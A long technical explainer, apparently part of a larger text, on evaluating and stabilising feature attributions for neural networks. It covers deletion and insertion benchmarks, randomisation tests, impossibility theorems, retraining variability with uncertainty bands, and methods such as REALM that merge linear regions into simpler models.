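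Ra-NEM, a new method from the same researchers, had the highest average, 0.494. It trains a second network to produce rankings that do well on these same curves, so its high score shows that the training worked but is not independent evidence of faithfulness. Ra-NEM also needed the fewest altered pixels to change the predicted class on the two networks where the researchers tested this, but that is another removal test.

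*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, November 2026) reports deletion and insertion scores separately. It tests two networks on photographs of everyday objects, pets and flowers, and fills in missing pixels with the average colour of the training images. The scores below are averages over all six combinations of network and photograph type.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
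|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, absolute values | 0.280 | 0.346 |
| Plain gradient, signed | 0.254 | 0.244 |
| Gradient times input | 0.199 | 0.293 |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Integrated gradients, one random-noise reference | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| Expected gradients | 0.174 | 0.372 |
| Integrated gradients, average of 16 random-noise references | 0.090 | 0.458 |

Expected gradients score better than plain gradients and standard integrated gradients on both deletion and insertion, and averaging over 16 random-noise references scores better still. Absolute gradients have the worst deletion score in the table but beat standard integrated gradients on insertion. Switching between signed and absolute values, which many people treat as a matter of display, improves one score and worsens the other.

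The October and November results also conflict. Subtracting deletion from insertion in the November table gives 0.066 for absolute gradients and 0.013 for integrated gradients, the reverse of the October order. The studies used different networks, images and fill-in colours, so we can't be sure of the cause. The black reference probably hurt integrated gradients in November, because replacing it with a single random-noise image more than halved the deletion score.

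A removal test is more convincing when it compares two versions of one method that differ in a single choice. Kavak and Wachinger tested whether integrated gradients improve when an image generator supplies a curved path to the input. Earlier work had changed the path and the reference together. When they kept the reference and straightened the path, the straight version did significantly better in 33 of 48 comparisons for one generator and worse in 3. For the other generator, it did better in 10 and worse in 13. The curved paths therefore had no consistent advantage, and most of the improvement in earlier work probably came from replacing the black reference.

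Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels, so they don't test whether the contributions have the right size. Kavak and Wachinger tested this by removing random sets of pixels and correlating the fall in the output with the sum of the removed contributions. The correlation was 0.006 for absolute gradients, 0.024 for integrated gradients and 0.056 for expected gradients. The best method reached only 0.207. These heatmaps may point to useful pixels, but their values are poor estimates of how much the output would fall if each pixel were removed.

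### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (remove and retrain) to address the problem of unfamiliar images. It removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures the drop in accuracy. Because the new network is trained on images with blanked-out pixels, a large drop means the removed pixels carried information that the rest of the image could not replace.

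The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained network, not the original. If Ana's file lists her income in both dollars and euros but the model uses only the dollar figure, a faithful picture ranks the dollar figure first. But if we remove that figure and retrain, the new model can use the euro figure and be just as accurate. The picture would then score poorly on ROAR even though it is correct for the original model.

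Photographs contain a lot of this redundancy because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. A retrained network can also learn to recognise a removed object from the shape of the blanked-out area. ROAR is therefore better suited to finding which features a task needs than which features a particular network uses.

### Randomising the weights

A heatmap can look convincing because it traces the outlines in a photograph, whatever the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and comparing the heatmaps before and after. If the heatmap hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its heatmaps with those from a network trained on the true labels.

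Møller and colleagues ran a version of the weight test on 100 images and measured the rank correlation between the maps from before and after the weights were changed. The average correlation over the networks was 0.075 for plain gradients, 0.016 for integrated gradients and 0.015 for Grad-SHAP. All three methods pass, since the two maps are almost uncorrelated.

Averages can hide failures, though. Grad-CAM++, which builds heatmaps from a network's later layers, had a correlation of 0.240 on ResNet50 and −0.485 on VGG16, so on those networks the map kept a relationship to the original. Its average correlation was −0.082, which also looks like a pass.

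Kavak and Wachinger kept the weights fixed and changed the class the heatmap was supposed to explain. Two older methods, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, gave almost the same map for the correct class and a random one, with similarities of 0.9999 and 0.98 out of 1. The brightest pixel in these maps still fell on the object about 80% of the time. A map can therefore usually locate the object without showing why the network chose one class over another.

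These tests can only rule methods out, since a map of random numbers would pass both perfectly. Monke and colleagues also cite a critique by Yona and Greenfeld, who revisited the randomisation tests and concluded that evaluating heatmaps beyond visual inspection remains a fundamental challenge.

### What contributions cannot reveal

Some limits remain even if a method computes its contributions perfectly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau and colleagues, concerns methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity, in the paper's sense, means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

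A single feature is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that the reference is 0, the input is 2, and three models all output 0 at the reference and 1 at the input:

- The first rises to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat.
- The second rises steadily, with a slope of 0.5.
- The third rises to 1.5 at x = 1 and then falls with a slope of −0.5.

Any complete method gives x a contribution of 1 in all three models. But suppose an applicant needs an output of 1.2 to get a loan. In the first model, no nearby change to x helps. In the second, the applicant must raise x to 2.4, and in the third, lower it to 1.6. The contribution is correct each time, but the applicant can't tell from it what to do.

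The theorem generalises this example. People who use these methods are not guaranteed to do better than random guessing at working out how to change a decision, or whether a model relies on a feature it should ignore. The theorem assumes that the set of possible models is "mildly rich", which roughly means flexible enough to include models that agree on the contributions but behave differently near the input. It applies when no one makes strong assumptions about the training algorithm or the data. Very simple models are not rich enough for the theorem, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the methods still give wrong answers about them with significant probability.

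SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the two properties, and the theorem limits what a reader can infer from the resulting numbers. It does not cover plain gradients, which are not complete. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which makes it sound broader than it is.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate result about strongly correlated features. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a network that relies more on the first, and another run may produce an equally accurate network that relies more on the second. A ranking that places one feature above the other therefore cannot both stay the same across runs and be faithful to each network. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two features tied. The result holds for any type of model,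 and its proof is computer-checked.

### Class scores that differ when probabilities agree

Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out that adding the same function to every class score changes the score gradients but not the probabilities. Suppose the two-neuron output is the score for class A, and class B's score is always 0. If we add 5 × x1 to both scores, the slopes of class A's score at (0.9, 0.6) change from (0, 2) to (5, 2), so a map of the score now highlights x1 instead of x2.

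Each map is faithful to the score it describes, so both would pass a test of whether they reproduce that score. Either map can mislead a reader who takes it as an explanation of the probability. The November benchmark has this mismatch because Kavak and Wachinger computed contributions to the class score but measured deletion and insertion on the probability. Adding the same function to all the network's class scores would change its heatmaps and probably its benchmark results.

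We can avoid the problem by explaining the logarithm of the probability. Its slope is the slope of the class's own score minus the average slope over all classes, weighted by their probabilities:

slope of log p_A = slope of s_A − sum over classes k of p_k × slope of s_k

Because the probabilities are normalized to add up to 1, adding the same function to every score doesn't change them. In the example, class A's probability is 0.55 and the slopes are (0, 0.9) both before and after the addition.

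### How much methods disagree

Practitioners often run several methods on the same prediction and get different answers. Krishna and colleagues named this the "disagreement problem" in 2022. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna's group compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. A correlation of 1 would mean that both methods ranked the features in the same order, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated, so a typical pair of methods agreed only loosely on which features mattered most.

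Sarpong and Commey reply that choosing between explanations is usually a modelling decision, because it means choosing between assumptions. This is persuasive when the calculations are exact, as with the different contributions at (0.9, 0.6). It doesn't apply when a method estimates its own quantity badly, for instance from too few samples. Rerunning the method with more samples shows how much of a disagreement is noise.

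If two accurate methods use the same reference and fill in absent features the same way, their results differ mainly because of interactions between features. Kavak and Wachinger prove a version of this for methods that follow a path from the reference to the input. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, every path gives the same contributions. The results of Monke and colleagues fit this pattern. SHAP and BreakDown differed by only 0.04% on the linear function, but by 37% on the diabetes progression data, where the order in which BreakDown adds the features can matter. When two such methods differ greatly, a plot of the interaction is likely to be more useful than a bar chart from a third method.

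## How pictures change with the input and with retraining

A picture can match the network exactly and still change greatly when the input moves slightly, when the software draws new random samples, or when someone retrains the network. These changes have different causes, so we need to measure them separately.

### Jumps at region boundaries

A ReLU network's output is continuous, but its coefficients jump where a unit switches on or off. In the two-neuron example, the second unit switches along the line x1 = x2. The inputs (0.71, 0.70) and (0.70, 0.71) lie on opposite sides of this line and give outputs of 0.40 and 0.41. The table shows the values that five methods assign to x1 and x2, with (0, 0) as the reference where a method needs one.

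| Method | At (0.71, 0.70) | At (0.70, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 and 1.40 | 0.70 and 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.50 and 0.90 | 0.20 and 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | 0.47 and 1.53 | 0.53 and 1.47 |
| Shapley values | −0.155 and 0.555 | −0.145 and 0.555 |

Each set of coefficients is correct on its own side of the line. Shapley values barely change because they depend only on the network's outputs, which have no jumps.

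Integrated gradients usually change gradually too, but they jump here because the reference lies on the boundary, so the whole path to each input runs alongside the boundary. The path to one input stays in the bottom and right regions, while the path to the other stays in the left and top regions. A reference away from the line x1 = x2 would avoid the jump.

SmoothGrad averages over both sides of the boundary, so its slopes lie about halfway between those of the two formulas. Agarwal and colleagues proved that slopes from SmoothGrad and C-LIME can change only at a limited rate as the input moves. The limit is higher for networks with steeper gradients and lower for larger σ, but does not depend on the number of features. But averaging also hides the switch from a region where x1 has no effect to one where it does.

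### Measuring sensitivity to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured sensitivity by dividing the change in an explanation by the change in the input. For the two inputs in the table, this ratio is 100 for the coefficients, 5.6 for SmoothGrad and 0.7 for Shapley values. The ratio for the coefficients has no upper limit, and would rise to 1,000 if the two inputs were ten times closer together across the boundary.

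For each input they tested, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched nearby for the point where the explanation changed most relative to the change in the input. In a photograph of a bull mastiff, an almost invisible change moved the predicted probability from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different gradient map. Adding random noise to a handwritten digit hardly changed the predicted probability but greatly changed the explanations from LIME and occlusion. Overall, methods that query the model on altered inputs were less stable than gradient methods.

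The photograph is a worst case, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary change has this effect. LIME and SHAP draw random samples, so part of their measured sensitivity may be noise between runs. The ratio magnifies this noise when two inputs are close.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that whether an explanation should be steadier than the network depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a network needs to see all its sensitivities, while someone studying the underlying phenomenon needs the features that matter consistently. A good compromise is to report exact coefficients with the distance to the nearest boundary, which is only 0.007 at (0.71, 0.70).

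### Noisy gradients in deep networks

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) compared slopes in shallow and deep networks with random weights. Each network had one input and 200 ReLU units per hidden layer, and they computed its slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the slopes resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, they resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

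The correlation between the slopes at two inputs falls with depth because the slopes share a smaller fraction of their paths, which run only through units that are on. For two typical inputs, half the units in a layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both, so half the units that are on for one input are also on for the other. The fraction of shared paths therefore halves with every layer. Because the weights are random, paths that are not shared contribute nothing to the correlation on average, so the correlation is 1/2^L after L layers, or about 0.001 after ten.

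Residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input, lose this correlation much more slowly. With batch normalization, which rescales the values that units receive, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L. If the network also multiplies each layer's result by 0.1 before adding it, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 after 100 layers.

These results describe networks before training, so they don't show how noisy the slopes of a given trained network are. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to make the slopes less noisy. In the experiment behind SmoothGrad, the slopes of a trained image network still fluctuated a lot.

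### Different answers on repeated runs

Exact coefficients for a given network and input are the same on every run, but methods that use random samples give slightly different answers each time. In the two-neuron example at (0.9, 0.6), the true average slope for x1 under SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 is 0.11. With 50 noisy copies, the estimate has a standard error of 0.06, so about 95% of runs give a slope between −0.01 and 0.22. The slope for x2 has the same standard error, but this is small relative to its value of 1.82. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so 5,000 copies would reduce it to 0.006.

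LIME's results can vary far more than this when there are many features. When Barua and colleagues ran it repeatedly, it ranked the spam features in almost unrelated orders.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained each prediction five times with Kernel SHAP to measure how much its results vary. Each time, they drew a new sample of 100 training cases to fill in absent features. The table shows how often the feature with the largest contribution changed for an FT-Transformer, a type of neural network.

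| Data set | Features | Test cases | Pairs of runs with different top features | Cases where the five runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On the last data set, the software could evaluate every set of features, so the variation came from the choice of the 100 training cases. The contributions changed little between runs, but even small changes can reorder features whose contributions are nearly equal. The ranking could be unstable even when the prediction was confident.

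Runs agree more often when SHAP uses a larger random sample of training cases. On the Give Me Some Credit data, the set of top three features differed in 49% of pairs of runs with 100 cases and in 19% with 1,600. A common shortcut is to replace the random sample with a fixed number of cluster centres. This makes runs agree much more closely, but the agreement is not evidence of accuracy, because using cluster centres also changes the quantity that SHAP estimates. For a decision tree on the same data, the top three features differed from those computed with the full training set in 89% of comparisons using cluster centres and 6% using random samples.

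In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues increased the sample sizes until the contributions hardly changed, and settled on 3,000 for LIME. This check is sensible, but Hwang's results suggest that it should cover the ranking of the contributions as well as their sizes.

### Two features that carry the same information

Retraining can change the coefficients even when we compute them exactly. Suppose x1 and x2 are nearly equal in every training case. The formulas x1 + x2, 2 × x1, and 5 × x1 − 3 × x2 then make nearly the same predictions. The data determine that the two coefficients sum to 2, but provide almost no information about how to divide that sum between them.

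The starting weights can determine how training divides weight between two inputs. Suppose we train the formula a × x1 + b × x2 by gradient descent, and x1 always equals x2. Every training step then changes a and b by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. Starting from a = 0.3 and b = −0.1, training ends at 1.2 and 0.8. Starting from −0.9 and 0.7, it ends at 0.2 and 1.8. Both formulas fit the data perfectly, but x1 appears to matter more in the first and x2 in the second.

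If the features are only nearly equal, training can correct the difference, but very slowly. Noise in the data also has a large effect on the coefficients. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of 0.99 between two features makes the variance of each coefficient about 50 times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated.

The same problem affects neural networks, which can have different slopes in any direction where the data hardly vary. In an example from genetics, *Position* (2026) compares networks that differ only in their random seeds and predict about equally well. Most of the true slopes were around 0.1, but the variance between networks exceeded 0.01, so the standard deviation was as large as the slopes themselves. When the networks also received a label for the experimental design, their predictions for hypothetical cases agreed much more closely. They had disagreed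 because they lacked this information, which more accurate training would not have supplied.

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that two classifiers can assign the same class to every input and still have arbitrarily different gradients, except close to the boundary between the classes. Their construction starts with any bounded, continuous function made of smooth pieces and shifts it up or down in each area until its sign matches the required class, which leaves its gradients unchanged. The theorem applies only to agreement on the predicted class, because two networks that give the same numerical output throughout an area must also have the same gradients there.

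### How much retraining changes the picture

Black and colleagues trained 500 networks on each of several data sets, changing only the random seed. They took the five features with the largest gradients for a test case and measured the share that two networks had in common. In a separate experiment, they kept the seed fixed and removed one training case. For comparison, they measured the overlap between different test cases in the same network.

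| Data set | Same case, new seed | Same case, one training case removed | Different cases, same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Census income | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Epileptic seizures | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Warfarin doses | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Taiwan credit cards | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

On German Credit, two networks shared fewer than two of their top five features for the same applicant. That is hardly more than the overlap between different applicants within a single network. The small training set, about 800 cases, probably contributed. The seizure networks overlapped even less, although they were more than 97% accurate. Their features are successive readings of a brain signal, so correlation between neighbouring readings is a likely cause.

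Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of randomness in training in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained sets of 100 networks, and the networks in each set differed only in their starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They then compared pairs of networks with similar accuracy on inputs where both predicted the same class. On three tabular data sets, changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap between the networks' top features the most. The pattern was similar for gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP. This result fits the calculation above, in which the starting weights alone determined how the effect was divided between the two features.

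The differences between sources were smaller for images. Apicella and colleagues used a different type of network for the images, so they could not tell whether the data or the network caused this.

Whether retraining or sampling noise changes explanations more depends on the data. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed SHAP explanations more on their two small data sets, while rerunning SHAP changed them more on the two large ones. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), five equally accurate networks for each course gave very different importance scores, while rerunning the explanation method changed the scores much less.

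A separate concern is that people can deliberately alter a model's attributions while leaving its predictions almost unchanged, as Sarpong and Commey report.

### Drawing uncertainty bands

The right uncertainty band depends on the question. To explain why a particular network refused Ana a loan, we need only the variation between runs of the explanation method, and exact coefficients need no band at all. To learn how income relates to credit risk in general, we also need to know whether retrained networks agree. One way to draw this wider band is:

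1. Train about 20 networks with different random seeds, and leave out any that are clearly less accurate than the rest.
2. For every network, compute the coefficients or contributions at the same inputs, or the effect curve at the same feature values.
3. Plot the median, with a band that contains the middle 90% of the networks.

This band covers the randomness of training. To include the uncertainty from a limited sample, we can also bootstrap the data, which means training each network on a new set of cases drawn with replacement from the original training set.

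Networks have to be compared at inputs rather than by region, because regions from one network have no counterparts in another. The band is also different from variation between cases. In the two-neuron example, the violin plot for x1 is wide because its coefficient differs between regions, even though we know every coefficient exactly.

Separate bands can also hide a relationship between features. If x1 and x2 are nearly equal, their coefficients may both have wide bands even though the coefficients always sum to about 2, so a band for the sum would be narrow. A parallel coordinate plot with one line per network shows this relationship, because a network with a high coefficient for x1 has a low one for x2. Combining pixels may have a similar benefit. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) reports that region-based comparisons between networks stayed stable across seeds, even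 though attribution maps can vary.

For a single prediction, a table may be clearer than a band. Hwang and colleagues give this example of five SHAP runs for a loan applicant to whom the network assigned a 94% probability of being a bad risk.

| Feature | Median contribution | Range | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 3 |
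| Loan amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 |
| Existing loans | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 1 |

All six ranges overlap, so telling the applicant that savings mattered most would be misleading. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation across networks, or how often each feature ranks near the top.

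Five runs are enough to reveal a problem but not to measure it precisely. The range from the lowest to the highest result of five runs has only a two-thirds chance of containing the result of a sixth. With 20 runs, the chance of containing the next result is about 90%.

### What a band leaves out

A narrow band does not prove that the data determine a coefficient. In the example with two equal features, suppose every network starts with weights very close to zero. The difference between a and b is then tiny in every run, so both coefficients always end close to 1 and their bands are narrow. But 2 × x1 would fit the data just as well. Bootstrapping doesn't reveal this, because the two features are equal in every resampled training set. The band shows only the solutions that the training procedure tends to reach. Apicella and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for their own sets of networks.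 We should check the correlations between features even when the bands are narrow.

The band also depends on the type of model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models that predicted the same classes, making 93,510 comparisons across 24 data sets. The rank correlation between their SHAP values was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. Models of the same type agreed much more closely than, for example, a tree-based model and a linear one. One reason is that a linear model cannot represent interactions, so it divides their effects differently. A band from 20 networks of the same design would not show this disagreement.

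The band also does not reflect errors that all the networks share. If a lender's records leave out an important feature or contain biased decisions, every retrained network learns from the same flawed data. Training more networks makes the estimate of the band more precise but does not correct these errors.

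## Getting fewer and steadier coefficients

Exact coefficients are hard to use when a network has thousands of formulas, and hard to trust when many of those formulas each apply to only one training case. One remedy is to replace a trained network's formulas with fewer, each fitted to more cases. Another is to change the network so that its coefficients vary less between inputs, or so that it outputs the coefficients directly.

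### Merging regions

Sudjianto and colleagues merge regions that lie close together and have similar formulas. They start from the regions that contain training data:

1. Find the centre of each region, which is the average of its training cases.
2. Link each region to those with the nearest centres, and add links until all the regions are connected.
3. Repeatedly join the two linked clusters with the most similar coefficients and intercepts, until K clusters remain.
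4. Absorb any small cluster, for example one with fewer than 30 cases, into the nearest large one.
5. Fit a new linear model to the cases in each cluster.

The user can choose K by trying values from 1 to 20. When there are many features, the new models include a penalty that shrinks their coefficients, because correlated features would otherwise make the coefficients unstable.

In the two-neuron example, crossing the second unit's boundary changes both coefficients by 1 and leaves the intercept unchanged, a distance of √2. Crossing the first unit's boundary changes both coefficients and the intercept by 1, a distance of √3. With K = 2, the procedure therefore merges the left region with the bottom one and the top region with the right one. The table shows the least-squares fit to the network's output in each merged region.

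| Merged region | Original formulas | Refitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 below 1 | 0 and −x1 + x2 | −0.75 × x1 + 0.25 × x2 |
| x1 + x2 above 1 | x1 + x2 − 1 and 2 × x2 − 1 | 0.75 × x1 + 1.75 × x2 − 1.5 |

These two formulas reproduce 92% of the variation in the output, compared with 67% for the best single formula.

Which regions are joined depends partly on where zero lies on each feature's scale. If we subtract 0.5 from both features, every intercept becomes zero and both distances equal √2, so joining left with top would be just as good. Changing a feature's units also changes the distances, so it makes sense to standardise the features before merging.

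### What a refitted formula describes

The refitted slopes can differ from those of every original region. Below the line x1 + x2 = 1, the original slopes for x1 are 0 and −1, which average −0.5, but the refitted slope is −0.75 because the fitted line has to match the level of the output across both regions, including the bend between them. At (0.9, 0.6), raising x1 slightly doesn't change the network's output, but the merged formula gives x1 a slope of 0.75.

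The table above uses the network's output as the target of the fit, but Sudjianto and colleagues fit the new models to the recorded outcomes, such as whether each borrower defaulted. The network then determines only which borrowers share a formula. If the network had learned a wrong slope, refitting might correct it and hide the mistake.

A lender that still makes decisions with the original network should therefore not use the merged coefficients to explain those decisions. If the lender switches to the merged model, the coefficients are exact again, because the lender now uses them to make its decisions.

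### Accuracy after merging

The table shows performance on test data. The first four rows are averages over 100 repetitions, and the home-lending row comes from a single network. Lower errors and higher AUCs are better.

| Data set | Measure | Original network | Merged model | Regions after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wave | Mean squared error | 0.0486 | 0.0721 | 10.28 |
| Two circles | AUC | 0.9174 | 0.8720 | 9.38 |
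| Boston housing | Mean squared error | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 3.95 |
| FICO credit | AUC | 0.8002 | 0.8050 | 1.55 |
| Home lending | AUC | 0.8316 | 0.8388 | 3 |

Merging clearly reduced accuracy on the two synthetic data sets, because a few straight pieces poorly approximate a rapidly changing curve or a circular boundary. Sudjianto and colleagues describe the results there as close to the original network's, but this understates the loss on the wave, where the error rose by 48%.

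On the FICO data, merging left a single region in the run they plotted, so one logistic regression replaced 7,423 formulas. They conclude that the network was more complicated than the problem required. Merging did not lower AUC, though the gain was only about half the standard deviation between repetitions. A plain logistic regression is worth fitting before training a deep network on data like these.

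For home lending, merging reduced 62 regions to three. The largest group has 5,602 borrowers, of whom 46% defaulted, and its most important features are the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio. The second group has 747 borrowers with weak credit, of whom 90% defaulted, and its most important feature is whether the borrower is already behind on payments. The third group has 219 borrowers with strong credit, and the timing of the loan relative to the 2007 financial crisis is important. A longer prediction horizon lowers the predicted risk in the weak-credit group and raises it in the strong-credit group, which Sudjianto and colleagues consider consistent with credit theory.

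The evidence that merging improved this model is weak. Elsewhere in the same paper, the original network's test AUC is 0.8429, which would turn the small gain into a small loss. Three formulas may also be unnecessary. The largest group's formula has an AUC of 0.854 when applied to every training borrower, compared with 0.853 for the three formulas together. The third group's formula has an AUC of 0.987 on that group's training borrowers, but it has probably overfitted, because only about 32 of them defaulted and the model has 55 features.

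After merging, each coefficient is estimated from more cases, but the merged regions can still change between repetitions. Over the 100 repetitions, the number of merged regions had a standard deviation of 3.0 for the two-circles data and 1.3 for the housing data.

### Flattening the merged model

The merged model still needs the original network to assign cases to groups. *Flattening* removes this dependence by building a new network with one hidden layer and one ReLU unit per merged region. Each unit starts with the coefficients and intercept of its region's formula. Sudjianto and colleagues then fit the output weights and train the whole network a little further.

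The units do not switch on or off at the borders of the merged regions. In the two-neuron example, the first unit would start as max(0, −0.75 × x1 + 0.25 × x2). It is off wherever x2 is less than 3 × x1, which covers three quarters of the region it came from. The formulas are therefore only a starting point for training, and the final coefficients must be recomputed from the new network.

Flattening gives a network a good starting point. On the two circles, flattened networks had an average AUC of 0.885, compared with 0.828 for networks of the same size that started from random weights. On the wave data, the flattened networks had an error of 0.084, compared with 0.335 for the randomly started ones. For home lending, the flattened network had a test AUC of 0.8368 with three hidden units, which allow at most eight activation patterns.

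### Why p-values after merging are too small

Sudjianto and colleagues also calculate p-values and confidence intervals for the merged coefficients. They use the Wald test, which divides each coefficient by its standard error. In the two largest merged regions of the circles data, every coefficient was at least 3.6 standard errors from zero, and all the p-values were below 0.001.

The test assumes that the regions were fixed before anyone looked at the outcomes. Here the same outcomes were used to train the network, form the regions and run the test. Merging tends to group cases whose slopes look alike, and some of that similarity is due to chance.

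Merging cells by the sign of their estimated slopes can make noise look significant. Suppose an outcome is pure noise, and we divide the cases into 20 equal cells using one feature and estimate the slope for income in each cell. The estimates differ from zero by 0.8 standard errors on average. If we merge the ten or so cells with positive slopes, the combined slope is still about 0.8 of a cell's standard error. But its own standard error is √10 times smaller, which puts it 2.5 standard errors from zero. The usual test then gives a p-value of about 0.01, even though income has no effect on the outcome.

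The merging algorithm is less extreme, because it joins only nearby regions and compares the network's coefficients instead of separate estimates. The circles results would probably still hold after a correction, but a p-value of 0.03 in a merged region is weak evidence. The simplest correction is to train the network and choose the regions on one half of the data, then refit and test the coefficients on the other half. A bootstrap that keeps the regions fixed does not solve the problem.

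### Merging by predictions instead of coefficients

Seo, Lin and Li (2021), in *Mixture of Linear Models Co-supervised by Deep Neural Networks*, merge local linear models that make similar predictions. They first cluster the outputs of each hidden layer and put two cases in the same cell if they share a cluster in every layer. They then fit a linear model in each cell, using its real cases and 100 artificial ones near its centre, with outcomes supplied by the network. The distance between two cells is the average squared difference between their models' predictions on the cases from both cells. They merge the closest cells and fit a new linear model to each group.

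This distance does not depend on the units of the features or on where zero lies. In the two-neuron example, it is 1/6 for every pair of regions that share a boundary, so using it does not arbitrarily favor joining the left region with the bottom one.

To describe the groups, Seo and colleagues look for a few features that separate each group from the rest, or for simple decision-tree rules that pick out areas where one group dominates. They acknowledge that neither search is certain to succeed. If both fail, a reader can see each group's coefficients but not which cases they apply to.

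### REALM

Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, explain group membership with a second linear model. Their method has three stages:

1. Train a *student*, a network with a single wide hidden layer, to imitate the deep network. The student had 256 hidden units for tables of data.
2. Record which of the student's units are on for each case, and cluster these activation patterns into K groups. Mismatches on active units count more than mismatches on inactive ones.
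3. Fit a linear model for each group, with a penalty intended to set unimportant coefficients to zero. Separately, fit a logistic regression, called the *explanatory gate*, that predicts a case's group from its features.

The prediction is a weighted average of the groups' linear models, and one group usually gets nearly all the weight. If a group has too few cases, the method adds artificial ones, and the deep network supplies their outcomes.

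The two-neuron example already has a single hidden layer, so it can serve as its own student. With K = 4, the groups are the four regions, and each linear model is the exact formula for its region. The gate can also be exact if we measure both features from the centre of the square and use −x1, x1, x2 and −x2 as the scores for the left, right, top and bottom groups. The highest score then always identifies the correct group. A reader can see that a high x2 puts a case in the top group, where both coefficients are 1.

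Cheng and colleagues compared REALM with other models on three tabular data sets. The table shows the average root-mean-square error for the first two data sets and the average AUC for the third, over five runs. SEE-Net is a later method related to that of Seo and colleagues, and XGBoost is a standard form of boosted trees.

| Model | Bicycle rentals (error) | California houses (error) | Forest type (AUC) |
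|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 203.5 | 0.830 | 0.937 |
| SEE-Net | 263.0 | 3.893 | 0.924 |
| Seo and colleagues' method, before merging | 875.5 | 0.651 | 0.816 |
| REALM | 142.3 | 0.608 | 0.963 |
| Student network | 90.4 | 0.525 | 0.991 |
| Deep network | 89.5 | 0.515 | 0.995 |
| XGBoost | 89.4 | 0.461 | 0.986 |

REALM was the most accurate of the readable models. It closed about half the accuracy gap between a single linear model and the deep network on the bicycle and forest data, and 70% of it on the housing data. The student was nearly as accurate as the deep network, so most of REALM's lost accuracy came from grouping the student's patterns and fitting straight lines.

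The comparison with the rival methods is less reliable. On the bicycle data, Seo and colleagues' method had an error four times that of ordinary linear regression, with a standard deviation of 379 across runs. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to instability in their experimental setup, and a better-tuned version might have a much lower error.

The linear models contribute substantially to the predictions. When Cheng and colleagues replaced each linear model with its group's average outcome or mix of classes, performance fell on all six data sets they used, three of which contained images.

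### Coefficients that change sign between groups

In one run on the California data, the coefficient for house age was 0.74 in one group and −0.33 in another. On the forest data, the coefficient for one soil type was −7.77 in one group and 7.76 in another.

Cheng and colleagues interpret the changes of sign as different local rules. That may be right, but these coefficients come from single runs. The standard deviations they report across runs are for accuracy, so they show only that REALM predicts consistently. To check whether its coefficients are also stable, we would have to compare them at the same inputs across runs.

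The linear models are also less sparse than intended, so a reader still has to consider almost every feature in every group. In the largest group, the models kept an average of 17.3 of the 19 bicycle features and all 8 housing features.

### The number of groups

The bicycle model used 50 groups, the forest model 30 and the California model 150. The California model has eight features, so its 150 groups have 1,350 coefficients, including intercepts. Its training set has 13,209 cases, an average of 88 per group. The method adds artificial cases to any group with fewer than 100, so many of the California coefficients are estimated partly from artificial cases.

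Group membership was also harder to explain on the California data, where the gate identified groups with an AUC of 0.738, compared with 0.988 for bicycles and 1.000 for forests. Yet when Cheng and colleagues let the gate assign the cases and refitted the linear models, the California error fell slightly. The exact group boundaries may therefore matter less than having many local models.

More groups can follow a curved function more closely, but each group then has less data. On the California and forest data, accuracy kept improving up to 200 groups, the largest number tested. On the bicycle data, accuracy was best with 10 groups, with an error of 134.7, and worsened with more.

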